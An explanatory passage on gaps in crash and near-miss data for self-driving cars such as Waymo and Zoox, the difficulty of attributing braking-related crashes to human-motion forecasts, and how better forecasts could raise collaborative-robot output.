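Public crash data cover only one side of the trade-off between safety and undue caution, because US companies must report crashes but not needless stops that end without one. No national rule makes them report the miles they drive either, so Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo, which publishes its mileage, with human drivers. Arizona legislators proposed making companies report near misses, but their bill failed. NHTSA obtained a record of hard braking from Zoox, but the agency's closing report does not give the number of events or the miles driven.

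Crash classifications can also hide people's role in a crash. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as involving a pedestrian only if a vehicle touched one. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and the driver behind runs into it, the crash is classified as rear-end, although the car's forecast of the pedestrian may have caused it.

Even a detailed crash report rarely shows whether the human model or another part of the system was responsible. In one crash that Understanding AI describes, a Zoox braked because an oncoming car "accelerated abruptly", and another vehicle hit it from behind. The human model might have wrongly forecast that the oncoming driver would turn across the Zoox's path. The sensors might have overestimated the acceleration, or the forecast might have been reasonable and the planner too quick to brake. In another crash, a Waymo stopped for a possible emergency vehicle that may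 not have existed, which suggests a sensor error, but the report does not confirm this.

Investigators need the vehicle's internal records to tell these explanations apart, including what it detected, which movements it forecast and what it would otherwise have done. The NTSB reconstructed much of this for Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, and companies could do the same for a random sample of hard stops. If the vehicle tracked the person correctly and the person's actual path stayed well outside the vehicle's, either the human model or the planner's use of it was probably too pessimistic.

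### Output on collaborative robots

A better forecast is worth having for a robot that works beside people only if the robot gets more work done at the same level of safety. Thumm and colleagues' prediction sets were usually much smaller than sets based on physical limits, but a smaller set saves time only when it lets the robot arm keep moving where it would otherwise have slowed or stopped.

The possible gain depends on how much time the arm spends waiting for people. If it waits for 10% of each work cycle, halving the wait raises output by about 5%, and removing it raises output by 11%. If it waits for half of the cycle, removing the wait doubles output. The same forecasting model could therefore raise output a lot at a crowded workstation but hardly at all at a quiet one.

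In a laboratory experiment published in 2015, Przemyslaw Lasota and Julie Shah measured both safety and efficiency when people shared a task with a robot arm. The arm either took the shortest path or planned its movements around the person's predicted position. When it planned around the person, participants finished about 6% sooner and the robot was idle for 17% less time, even though the average distance between person and robot was 15% greater. A factory trial would also need to count finished parts and safety stops over whole shifts, since workers may move differently once they are tired or used to the robot.
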